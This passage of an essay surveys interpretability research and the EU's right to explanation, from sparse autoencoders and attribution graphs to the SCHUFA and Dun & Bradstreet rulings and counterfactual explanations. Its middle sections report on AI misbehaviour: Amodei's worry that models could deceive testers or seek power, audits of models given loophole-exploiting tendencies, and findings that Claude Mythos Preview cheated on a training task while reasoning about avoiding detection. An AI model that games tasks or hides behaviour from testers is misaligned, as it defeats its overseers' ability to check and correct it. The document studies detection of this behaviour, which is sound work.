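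*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes this attempt to reverse-engineer InceptionV1 as the original project of mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic (2023) defines the aim as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole. Neurons are the obvious components, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept with a combination of neurons, and that these combinations overlap.

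Sparse autoencoders were meant to undo this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes in the activations of one layer and must reproduce them, using a much larger set of units of which only a few may be active at a time. Its training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |uⱼ|

where a is the original list of activations, â is the reproduction, and uⱼ are the activities of the new units. The second term, scaled by λ, penalises activity, and it is the same kind of penalty that the Lasso uses in LIME. The units that survive often correspond to recognisable concepts, and researchers call them features. Anthropic found over 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and used another AI system to label them. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

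AI companies paid for much of this research and published a good deal of it themselves. The early circuits articles appeared in *Distill*, an online journal of interactive articles. When *Distill* paused publication, the Anthropic team began posting on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, about whether language models can be turned into "human-understandable computer programs". The field has since spread beyond the companies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) was written by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, nonprofit research groups such as Apollo Research and FAR AI, and universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern.

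Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) estimates that tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the first successes with sparse autoencoders in 2023. Disappointment followed in 2024 and 2025. Different teams extracted different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. On practical tasks such as lie detection, the new tools generally did no better than simpler methods.

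### What worry about advanced AI contributed

Olah has described the work in terms of curiosity. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* (2025) quotes his question behind the research: "What are the algorithms that are embedded in these models?" Olah added that the answers might help companies make AI systems follow human rules reliably. Anthropic's own material puts safety first. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) warns that without understanding a network it is "hard to certify that a model is truly safe". *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet, calls this lack of understanding a fundamental problem for AI safety.

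Amodei argues that because a language model's behaviour emerges from training and is not written line by line, training could produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, although nobody intended it. Testing from outside is an unreliable way to detect this, since such a model would also deceive its testers. Amodei compares it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He concludes that developers need something like an MRI scan for models. He expected such a tool within five to ten years, but thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore describes a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, and sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

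The argument is weakest on evidence. In 2025 Amodei conceded that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world settings. He attributed this partly to the models' opacity, which prevented anyone from detecting such behavior. That may be true, but it also means a lack of evidence cannot count against the worry. Amodei also heads a company that plans to sell interpretability, and he openly promises to use it for a "unique advantage" in industries that especially value explanations.

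Law takes up little space in the essay. Amodei mentions that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain decisions. He lists this after deception and misuse among the problems caused by opacity, and presents the duty to explain as something that keeps Anthropic's products out of a market. He opposes legally requiring companies to scan their models, because the practice is so new that it isn't clear what a law should ask for. He recommends requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. Such a law would build on existing research, whereas the GDPR is usually said to have prompted research.

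### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, produced particular answers (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They used attribution graphs, in which each node is a feature that was active while the model processed the prompt and each arrow shows how strongly one feature contributed to another. The method resembles feature attribution, but it scores contributions between internal components as well as those from the input.

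In an example from Amodei, someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". In another example, researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Features for words that rhyme with "grab it", including "rabbit", were active before Claude began the second line, which surprised the researchers because they had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end. Researchers can also test a graph by raising or lowering a feature and watching how the output changes, which is a better check than asking whether the graph looks plausible. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier experiment, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

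At the time, tracing circuits was slow and partly manual. Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of them, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Attribution graphs depend on features from a second network, which may not match what the original model computes. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits described in the model's own neurons are as sparse as those described in autoencoder features. If that holds generally, researchers could trace circuits without the second network.

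The larger dispute began on 15 October 2026, when Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejected evidence for superposition that Cammarata and Olah had found together in 2019. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. It also fires for foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes reduce its activation. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata attributes the messy neurons mainly to design faults and poor tools.

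Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Each neuron has two poles because Cammarata counts its positive and negative activations separately. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by the most generous measure. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary of October 2026, points out that the two figures do not measure the same thing. The models, the tools and the criteria all changed in between. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison on GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. In a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70%. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference from the 2023 figure, but a looser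 standard might.

Almost any set of pictures has something in common if the description can be vague enough, so it matters a great deal how loosely a single meaning is defined. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines it too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him calling the essay "not a significant update" to the overall picture. A description is more convincing if it predicts when the neuron will fire on new text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, ran tests of this kind and found neurons to be "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable".

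Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describes a neuron in a small open model that adds the name "John" for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, but facts were usually spread over many neurons. Other researchers at Anthropic still held the older view that neurons are mixtures that contribute to several features, as in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), published that August.

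Nanda's other objection is about completeness, and better descriptions of single neurons do not answer it. Several harmless-looking neurons might do something harmful in combination, and a researcher who has labelled each of them correctly could still miss it. A partial picture is often enough for debugging, but it is much less useful to someone who wants assurance that a model is not hiding anything.

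### Use in tests before release

Anthropic first tried its interpretability tools on models with planted faults. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one team gave a model a bad tendency, such as exploiting a loophole in its task, and several other teams had to work out what was wrong. Multiple teams succeeded, some with help from the tools. Since other teams could also use ordinary methods, the exercise showed that the tools can help but not that they were necessary.

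By 2026 Anthropic was using such tools on models it was preparing to release. Menéame's *Autocodificadores del Lenguaje Natural*, a Spanish summary of the company's announcement, describes one of these tools, the natural-language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activations into readable text. In safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, this text suggested that the models thought they were being tested more often than their answers showed. That matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the text indicated that the model was working out how to avoid detection.

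Outside testers could hardly have obtained this evidence from the answers alone, but the text needs checking because, as Lipton warned, fluent text can sound right without describing the computation. An autoencoder has some protection against this, because its training rewards descriptions from which a network can rebuild the original numbers. Even so, a human reader may take a different meaning from the words.

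Features from neurons have had more modest results so far. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered through further training. These results are useful because the method needs no training of its own, but labelled examples still work better when someone already knows what to look for.

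### Without a law, a hospital or a car

LIME would probably exist even without high-stakes uses, the GDPR or adversarial examples. Ribeiro and colleagues released it in February 2016, about two months before the EU adopted the GDPR. Drafts of the regulation had been public since 2012, so they could have influenced LIME, but the paper shows no sign that they did. Medical uses are a slightly more likely influence, because the paper cites medical models and uses a flu diagnosis as an example. But the algorithm doesn't depend on that example, since LIME handles a symptom the same way as a word in a newsgroup post.

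The case is even clearer for SHAP. Its game theory dates from the 1950s, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already applied it to machine learning, and the question Lundberg and Lee answered arose from other researchers' algorithms. Legal duties and hospitals may have changed how many people use the two methods, but that doesn't explain why researchers invented them.

Mechanistic interpretability also did not depend on laws or on uses in hospitals and cars, but it needed money, and much of that appears to have come from people worried about advanced AI. The work on image models would probably have happened without that worry, since curiosity was enough to motivate research on vision networks in 2013. Sparse autoencoders might well have followed, because they adapt an existing technique from signal processing and Amodei acknowledges that others arrived at them in parallel with Anthropic. It is harder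 to imagine research on the same scale without worry about advanced AI. A lender explaining a refusal needs a few reasons for one decision, which LIME would provide with K set to five. A developer who fears an unknown fault must search the whole model, which is why Anthropic catalogued 30 million features and needed another AI system to label them.

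## The GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation

The EU adopted the GDPR, its main law on personal data, on 27 April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. LIME and SHAP show no sign of its influence, but by early 2017 machine-learning researchers were citing it as a reason to work on explanations. They were referring to a "right to explanation", a phrase that does not appear in the regulation. Lawyers disagreed about whether the regulation created such a right until the EU's highest court found in February 2025 that it did.

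### What the regulation requires

An EU regulation consists of articles, which are binding, and recitals, which are introductory paragraphs that give its reasons. Courts use the recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

Article 22 concerns decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A typical case is a lender's model that rejects an online application without an employee looking at it. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on contract or consent, it must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene, but Article 22 does not mention explanations.

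Articles 13, 14 and 15 require companies to tell people when they use automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the decision-making. Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of a decision.

| Provision | What a person gets | When | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Meaningful information about the logic involved | When the company obtains the data, or soon afterwards | Yes |
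| Article 15 | The same information, in the same words | Whenever the person asks | Yes |
| Article 22(3) | A human to intervene, a hearing, a chance to contest the decision | After the decision | Yes |
| Recital 71 | All the safeguards of Article 22(3), plus "an explanation of the decision reached" | After the decision | No |

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, which could mean that it protects only those who object. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data-protection authorities, read it in 2017 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. The Working Party also held that human involvement must be meaningful, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee approves every score without thinking.

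### An older right that hardly anyone used

Little of this was new in 2016. As Rijo recounts, a French law of 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, and the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 turned the idea into a general right. The Directive also entitled people to learn the logic behind an automated decision that significantly affected them. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a thesis written in 2014 and posted online much later, points out that this right is of little help to someone who does not know that a computer made the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a report written in 2018, calls the Directive's rule on automated decisions a "dead letter".

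This history suggests that the wording of the GDPR did not set off the research. By 2016 Europeans had been entitled to know the logic of automated decisions for about twenty years, yet the interpretability literature had stayed small. What had changed was that companies were beginning to use networks whose logic their own developers could not explain, and that the GDPR allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), which dates from 2019, describes stricter enforcement as the law's main new feature, but predicts that companies and courts will rarely apply Article 22.

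### "Will" and "may"

Machine learning researchers learned of the GDPR mainly through one short paper, which Goodman and Flaxman of the University of Oxford presented in the summer of 2016 at ICML's first workshop on human interpretability. In the abstract of the version they posted that August, they wrote that the law "will also effectively create" a right to explanation, which would let users ask for an explanation of any algorithmic decision about them.

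Goodman and Flaxman published the journal version, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2017), in *AI Magazine* that October with a more cautious abstract. They now wrote that the law "may also effectively create" the right once it is put into practice, and that the right covers only decisions that significantly affect the user. They also changed their earlier warning that the law "will pose" large challenges for industry to "may pose".

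*AI Magazine* accepted the article in July 2017. The legal reply from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had been public for about half a year by then, so the new wording may be a response to it. But most of the researchers who cited the right in the first year could read only the earlier, more confident version. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited the regulation in February 2017, eight months before the softer wording appeared in print. Lipton complained that machine-learning papers drew their account of the regulation from a single article, almost certainly this one.

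Goodman and Flaxman left the end of the abstract almost unchanged. In both versions, the law "highlights opportunities for computer scientists to take the lead" in designing algorithms that avoid discrimination and enable explanation. Researchers could accept this invitation whether or not the right existed.

### The lawyers' dispute

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), also at Oxford, argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. They distinguished explaining how a company's system works in general, such as which facts the model uses and roughly how it weighs them, from explaining why it refused a particular applicant. A company can give the first kind of explanation at any time, but the second only after the refusal.

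They then applied this distinction to the provisions. Article 22(3) lists the safeguards that companies must provide, and an explanation is not among them. The European Parliament had proposed a binding right to one in an earlier draft, but in the final text it appears only in the recital, so the omission looks deliberate. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains the data, normally before it makes a decision, so they can only require a general description. Article 15 is a stronger basis for a right to explanation, because people may ask for their information after a refusal, but it uses the same words as the other two articles, and the phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR gave people a limited "right to be informed". They thought this was too little and suggested ways to strengthen the law.

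Selbst and Powles, who replied the same year, argued that "meaningful" information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who needs it for purposes such as contesting a decision under Article 22(3). Someone who doesn't know why a lender refused them can hardly argue that the refusal was wrong. Selbst and Powles also doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of explanation. If a lender's model is a weighted sum, an applicant who knows the weights and their own data can work out exactly why they were refused. This argument is weaker for a neural network, because its weights also determine the decision but no applicant could work out the reasons from them.

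Other scholars found a right on different grounds. According to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), Malgieri and Comandé argued for a right to "legibility". Kaminski objected to dismissing the recitals and the regulators' guidelines, since courts and companies rely on both to interpret the articles. Kaminski also saw Article 22 as an algorithmic version of due process, the principle that people should have a chance to be heard before or after an authority rules on their case.

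The drafting history supports Wachter and colleagues, because the European Parliament wanted the right in the articles but the final text did not include it there. Selbst and Powles's reading fits the purpose of the law better, because a right to contest a decision is of little use to people who don't know the reasons for it. EU courts consider both the wording and the purpose of a provision, so nobody could be sure in 2017 how they would rule.

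Edwards and Veale (2017) questioned whether explanations would help people much. Most people lack the time and expertise to examine the reasons for every automated decision, so relying on them to do so is a poor way to police companies. Explanations of single decisions can also hide unfairness to groups. A woman who learns that a lender refused her because of her income does not learn that it refuses women more often than men with the same income. Edwards and Veale put more hope in outside certification and in duties that companies must meet before using a system, such as assessing its likely impact.

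A further doubt concerned the word "solely". Many systems produce a recommendation that a person then signs off on, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* notes that these seem to escape the prohibition. The lawmakers could have written the rule differently. Convention 108, a data-protection treaty of the Council of Europe (a separate body from the EU), gives people a right to know the reasoning behind data processing when a company or authority applies the results to them, even if the computer did not decide alone.

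### SCHUFA: who makes the decision

The Court of Justice of the EU issued its first major ruling on Article 22 on 7 December 2023. The ruling addressed who makes a decision when one company computes a score and another acts on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA had scored a loan applicant, and a bank then turned the applicant down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

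The Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have owed the applicant an explanation of the model. The bank had refused the applicant but did not know how the agency had computed the score, while the agency knew but could say it had not refused anyone. The ruling put the duty to explain on the agency, which holds the model and is the only party able to run LIME, SHAP or any other method on it.

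### A ten-euro phone contract

Just over a year later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered what companies have to tell people. The applicant, CK, had wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated credit assessment, had found that CK could not be relied on to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. Until then it had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent CK a score indicating very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal. The agency provided nothing further after the ruling, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for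 enforcing it, decided that the agency had done enough.

When CK sued again, the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list was close to a complete description of the calculation:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor;
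- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for instance an age band.

The expert also wanted the agency to hand over other scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice several questions, including whether "meaningful information" required this much disclosure.

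The Court first compared translations of Article 15. The French, Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the English and German that it must be both intelligible and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the information and reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles do, that people need it mainly to express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons.

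In paragraph 57 the Court concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The right covers both kinds of explanation that Wachter and colleagues had distinguished. The Court cited Recital 71 in support but based the right on Article 15, which, unlike a recital, is binding.

Under paragraph 59, companies cannot satisfy the requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Most of the expert's list would therefore fail if the agency simply sent it to CK. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

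Under paragraph 61, the complexity of the operations does not release companies from the duty to explain either. A lender that uses a deep network therefore has to find some way to explain it, and switching to a simpler model may be cheaper.

Companies also cannot deny access simply by invoking trade secrets. They must show the information they claim is secret to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court held that an Austrian law that as a rule denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

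The judgment does not mention LIME, SHAP or any other method, but it repeatedly requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". Read literally, this means the explanation must be faithful, and post hoc explanations such as those from LIME and SHAP are not always faithful. The agency's own answer illustrates the problem, since "equal weighting" and a good score could not account for a refusal. The Court held that the agency must explain the discrepancy. It did not say how to check whether an explanation is faithful, the point on which the expert's list was strongest. A short plain-language account is easier for CK to read than the formula but much harder to verify.

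heise's *ECJ*, a news report on the day of the ruling, noted that until then it had been unclear what exactly credit agencies had to disclose. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, asked whether the ruling would truly make scoring more transparent. The answer probably depends on the national courts and authorities that apply it, and on how many people ask.

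### What companies answer

There seem to be no published figures on how often people use these rights. Most of what is known about companies' answers comes from disputes that reached an authority or a court. The answers in those disputes are probably worse than average, because people who get a good answer have no reason to complain.

The process can be slow. In November 2018, an Austrian credit agency answered a request with three pages and denied that it made automated decisions. On 28 May 2025, more than six years later, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found the answer inadequate and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper one. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the agency had earlier claimed to have no specific scores for the person. The proceedings revealed that it had sent companies scores in 2016 and 2018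 indicating "very good creditworthiness". The agency also invoked trade secrets but, despite the court's repeated requests, did not show which information was secret.

Sometimes people don't know that there is anything to ask about. The Austrian energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft automatically rejected a customer because of an automated score from the agency KSV1870. According to noyb, the Vienna privacy group that brought the complaint, nobody informed the customer. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority barred KSV1870 from calculating and passing on scores about this customer for such decisions without consent. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority also ordered both companies to disclose more. The decision came 13 months after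 the complaint, which suggests that the SCHUFA ruling has made such cases easier to decide.

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far, for making fully automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about those decisions. Uber had automatically deactivated accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and drivers lost their income from the platform while their accounts were deactivated. The case grew out of complaints by 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed.

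In Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber says that it ended automatic fraud suspensions in 2021 and ratings-based deactivations in 2022, and that its policies now include human review and a way to dispute a suspension. These remedies follow Article 22 closely and don't require interpretability research. A company can comply with a ban on fully automated decisions by employing reviewers, regardless of how well models can be explained, so enforcing Article 22 may increase demand for reviewers more than for interpretability research.

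### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains an explicit right to explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment or access to essential services. A person affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that uses the system. These must cover the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

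Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it applies even when a computer did not make the decision alone. The duty to explain remains if a loan officer signs off on a score, for example. But Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision and the system's part in it, which an organisation might give without describing how the model arrived at its output.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI had postponed until 2 December 2027 the main rules for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amended text does not postpone Article 86 itself (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*), so people have formally had the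 right to an explanation since August. However, that right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are among those postponed. A company could therefore argue that it has nothing to explain until December 2027, and courts have had little time to consider the point.

The EU is also revising the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 so that it lists the cases in which companies may automate decisions, instead of giving people a "right not to be subject to" them. This would weaken the case for reading the article as a general prohibition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a position on the wider package. Under the Council's text, companies could treat a request for personal data as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention", according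 to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* rests on such requests, but an ordinary loan applicant should not be affected, since the example given is a flood of near-identical requests meant only to harm the company.

None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet. Negotiations will start only once the European Parliament has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until they finish, the current Article 22 and the Court's reading of Article 15 still apply.

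The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Companies may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, except when the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health data. The safeguards still include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it.

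### A motive without a specification

A possible legal duty was enough to motivate research, whether or not the right existed, because the threat of a fine persuades reviewers and funders. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025), the French version of the report that calls the old rule a dead letter, observes that attention to the GDPR's provision contributed to a debate across disciplines about explaining AI decisions, whatever the provision's practical effects turn out to be.

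Besides a motive, the designer of an explanation method needs to know who will read the explanation, how long it may be, whether it should describe the model or the decision, and how anyone will check that it is right. Until 2025 the only guidance on these points in the binding text was the word "meaningful". The Working Party's 2017 guidelines went a little further and recommended "simple ways" of telling people the rationale or the criteria behind a decision. They did not require companies to disclose the full algorithm, so a company could follow them with a paragraph of plain prose.

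The clearest binding right for people facing an automated decision was the right to contest it, but researchers did comparatively little work on it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds that XAI researchers have mainly read Article 22 and Recital 71 as promoting a right to explanations, which should help people contest decisions. Lipton had noted the lack of work on contestation ten years earlier. If the text of the law had shaped methods, one would expect more tools that help applicants find mistakes in their data or prepare an appeal, and fewer that rank a model's features. Before 2025, researchers building tools for the GDPR first had to decide what it ought to require.

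## Counterfactual explanations, a method designed around the GDPR

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box: Automated Decisions and the GDPR*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) tried to work out what an explanation of an automated decision should contain. They began with what a refused applicant might use an explanation for and designed a method to suit those uses. Wachter, a lawyer, and Mittelstadt, an ethicist, had already argued, together with Floridi, that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. Russell contributed the machine learning expertise. The longest part of the paper goes through the regulation's provisions.

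Wachter and colleagues settled on three uses for an explanation: understanding why a decision was made, contesting it, and finding out what to change to get a different decision next time. They thought the GDPR gave little support to any of these uses, and that none required knowing how the model works inside. In their standard example, a lender refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 a year and explains that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

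The idea of a counterfactual explanation comes from philosophy, where David Lewis and others had analysed statements about what would be true in the "closest possible world". A counterfactual explanation shows what a model's output depends on, whether or not that dependence is justified. For example, if someone trusts a stranger only because the stranger is a Capricorn, "You would not trust them if they were a Leo" correctly explains the trust, even though star signs have no effect on honesty.

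### What the law contributed

The GDPR's right of access must not harm trade secrets, so Wachter and colleagues wanted an explanation that discloses no weights, no formula and no data about other customers. The regulation also requires information to be concise and intelligible, and a counterfactual, written as a single if-then sentence, usually is. People may correct wrong data about themselves, but companies don't have to tell them which records influenced a decision, so someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of entries. A counterfactual identifies a few that mattered, such as income, so a loan applicant knows to check whether the lender recorded them correctly.

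Counterfactual explanations hide the model's workings only from the applicant. To produce one, the company has to run the model many times, and the usual algorithm also needs the model's gradients. Each explanation reveals one point at which the decision changes, so a single applicant learns very little about the formula, but someone who collected thousands of explanations could probably reconstruct much of it.

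Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to go further than the law required by offering counterfactuals for favourable decisions as well as refusals, and for decisions in which a human had taken part. Counterfactuals also had a political appeal. Companies' interest in secrecy was an obstacle to a binding right to explanation, and they would have less reason to resist explanations that were easy to produce and revealed no secrets.

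Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations for the public, so they rejected LIME's approach of fitting a simple model around one prediction. Such a model has to trade off its accuracy, its readability and the size of the region in which it holds, and nobody had studied how to convey those limits to lay people. In an appendix, Wachter and colleagues show that these models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable.

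The idea of explaining a model by changing its input is older than the GDPR. In 2013, Martens and Provost published a method that looks for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page "adult". Their method can only delete words, so it can't find changes to numerical values, such as a higher income. Wachter and colleagues extended the idea to numerical data and gave it a legal purpose.

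### The formula

To find a counterfactual, the computer holds a trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the input. For a model f, an applicant x and a desired score y′, it looks for the altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared gap between the altered applicant's score and the desired one. The second is the distance between the real applicant and the altered one, which penalizes every change. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. When λ is small, the best solution changes almost nothing and misses the target. The program therefore solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to y′. In the simplest case, where the score rises in a straight line with one feature, doubling λ halves the remaining gap, so the score gets very close to the target without reaching it.

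Almost any algorithm that can train the network can also do this search. The search may get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, so Wachter and colleagues started it from several random points and kept the best result. The other results are also useful because they describe different changes that would lead to the same outcome.

The choice of d decides which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues suggested

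d(x, x′) = Σ over k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people typically differ on feature k. To compute it, take everyone's distance from the median, then take the median of those distances. For five people earning £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £45,000 and £200,000, the median income is £30,000 and the median distance from it is £10,000. A rise of £15,000 therefore costs 1.5. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about £68,500, nearly all of it due to the one rich person, and dividing by that would make the same rise look trivial.

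The absolute values in the distance keep the list of changes short. Suppose an applicant needs two more points, and each of two features yields one point per unit of change. If the distance squares each change, moving both features by one unit gives a distance of 1 + 1 = 2 and moving one feature by two units gives 4, so the search spreads the change across both. With absolute values, both options give a distance of 2, and if one feature is even slightly more effective, the search changes only that one. With dozens of features, squaring tends to produce a long list of tiny adjustments, while absolute values tend to produce a list short enough to state in one sentence.

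### Law students with an impossible race

Wachter and colleagues showed the effect of the distance using records of American law students, a dataset known to produce models biased against black students. Their network, which has two hidden layers of 20 units, predicts first-year grades from a student's earlier grade average, law-school entrance exam score, and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. For each student, they asked what would have to be different for the predicted score to be 0, which is average.

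One student in the first version of the paper has a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 30.5 and a predicted score of −0.19. With plain Euclidean distance, which adds up squared differences without scaling them, the search returned a race of −0.65, a meaningless value because race only runs from 0 to 1. That small range also means that changing race adds little to the sum compared with changing the exam score. Raising the exam score by 2.5 points adds 2.5² = 6.25, whereas moving race to −0.65 adds at most 1.65² ≈ 2.7, when the student starts at 1. When Wachter and colleagues scaled each feature, the search instead returned an exam score of 33.0 with nothing else changed.

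Scaling was not the only repair they needed. The published version includes a white student with a predicted score of −0.57, for whom they tried several combinations:

| | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's real data | 2.7 | 18.3 | 0 |
| Plain squared distance | 2.9 | 18.4 | −1.0 |
| The same, with race limited to 0 or 1 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Scaled absolute distance, with race limited to 0 or 1 | 2.7 | 34.9 | 0 |

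Limiting race to its two real values still gave an unrealistic result, a grade average of 8.4, which is about twice the highest an American student normally gets. The scaled distance gave an answer the student could understand, though it required a large increase in an exam score, from 18.3 to 34.9.

Two of the five students in the published tables are black, and the final counterfactual for both of them includes being white. One of them would have needed an exam score of 33.5 and a different race. This is strong evidence that the network's prediction depends on race. Race doesn't appear in the counterfactuals for the three white students, although the same network scored them. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual can show that a protected characteristic mattered, but its absence from one doesn't prove that it didn't. They think large statistical comparisons are a better way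 to find systematic bias.

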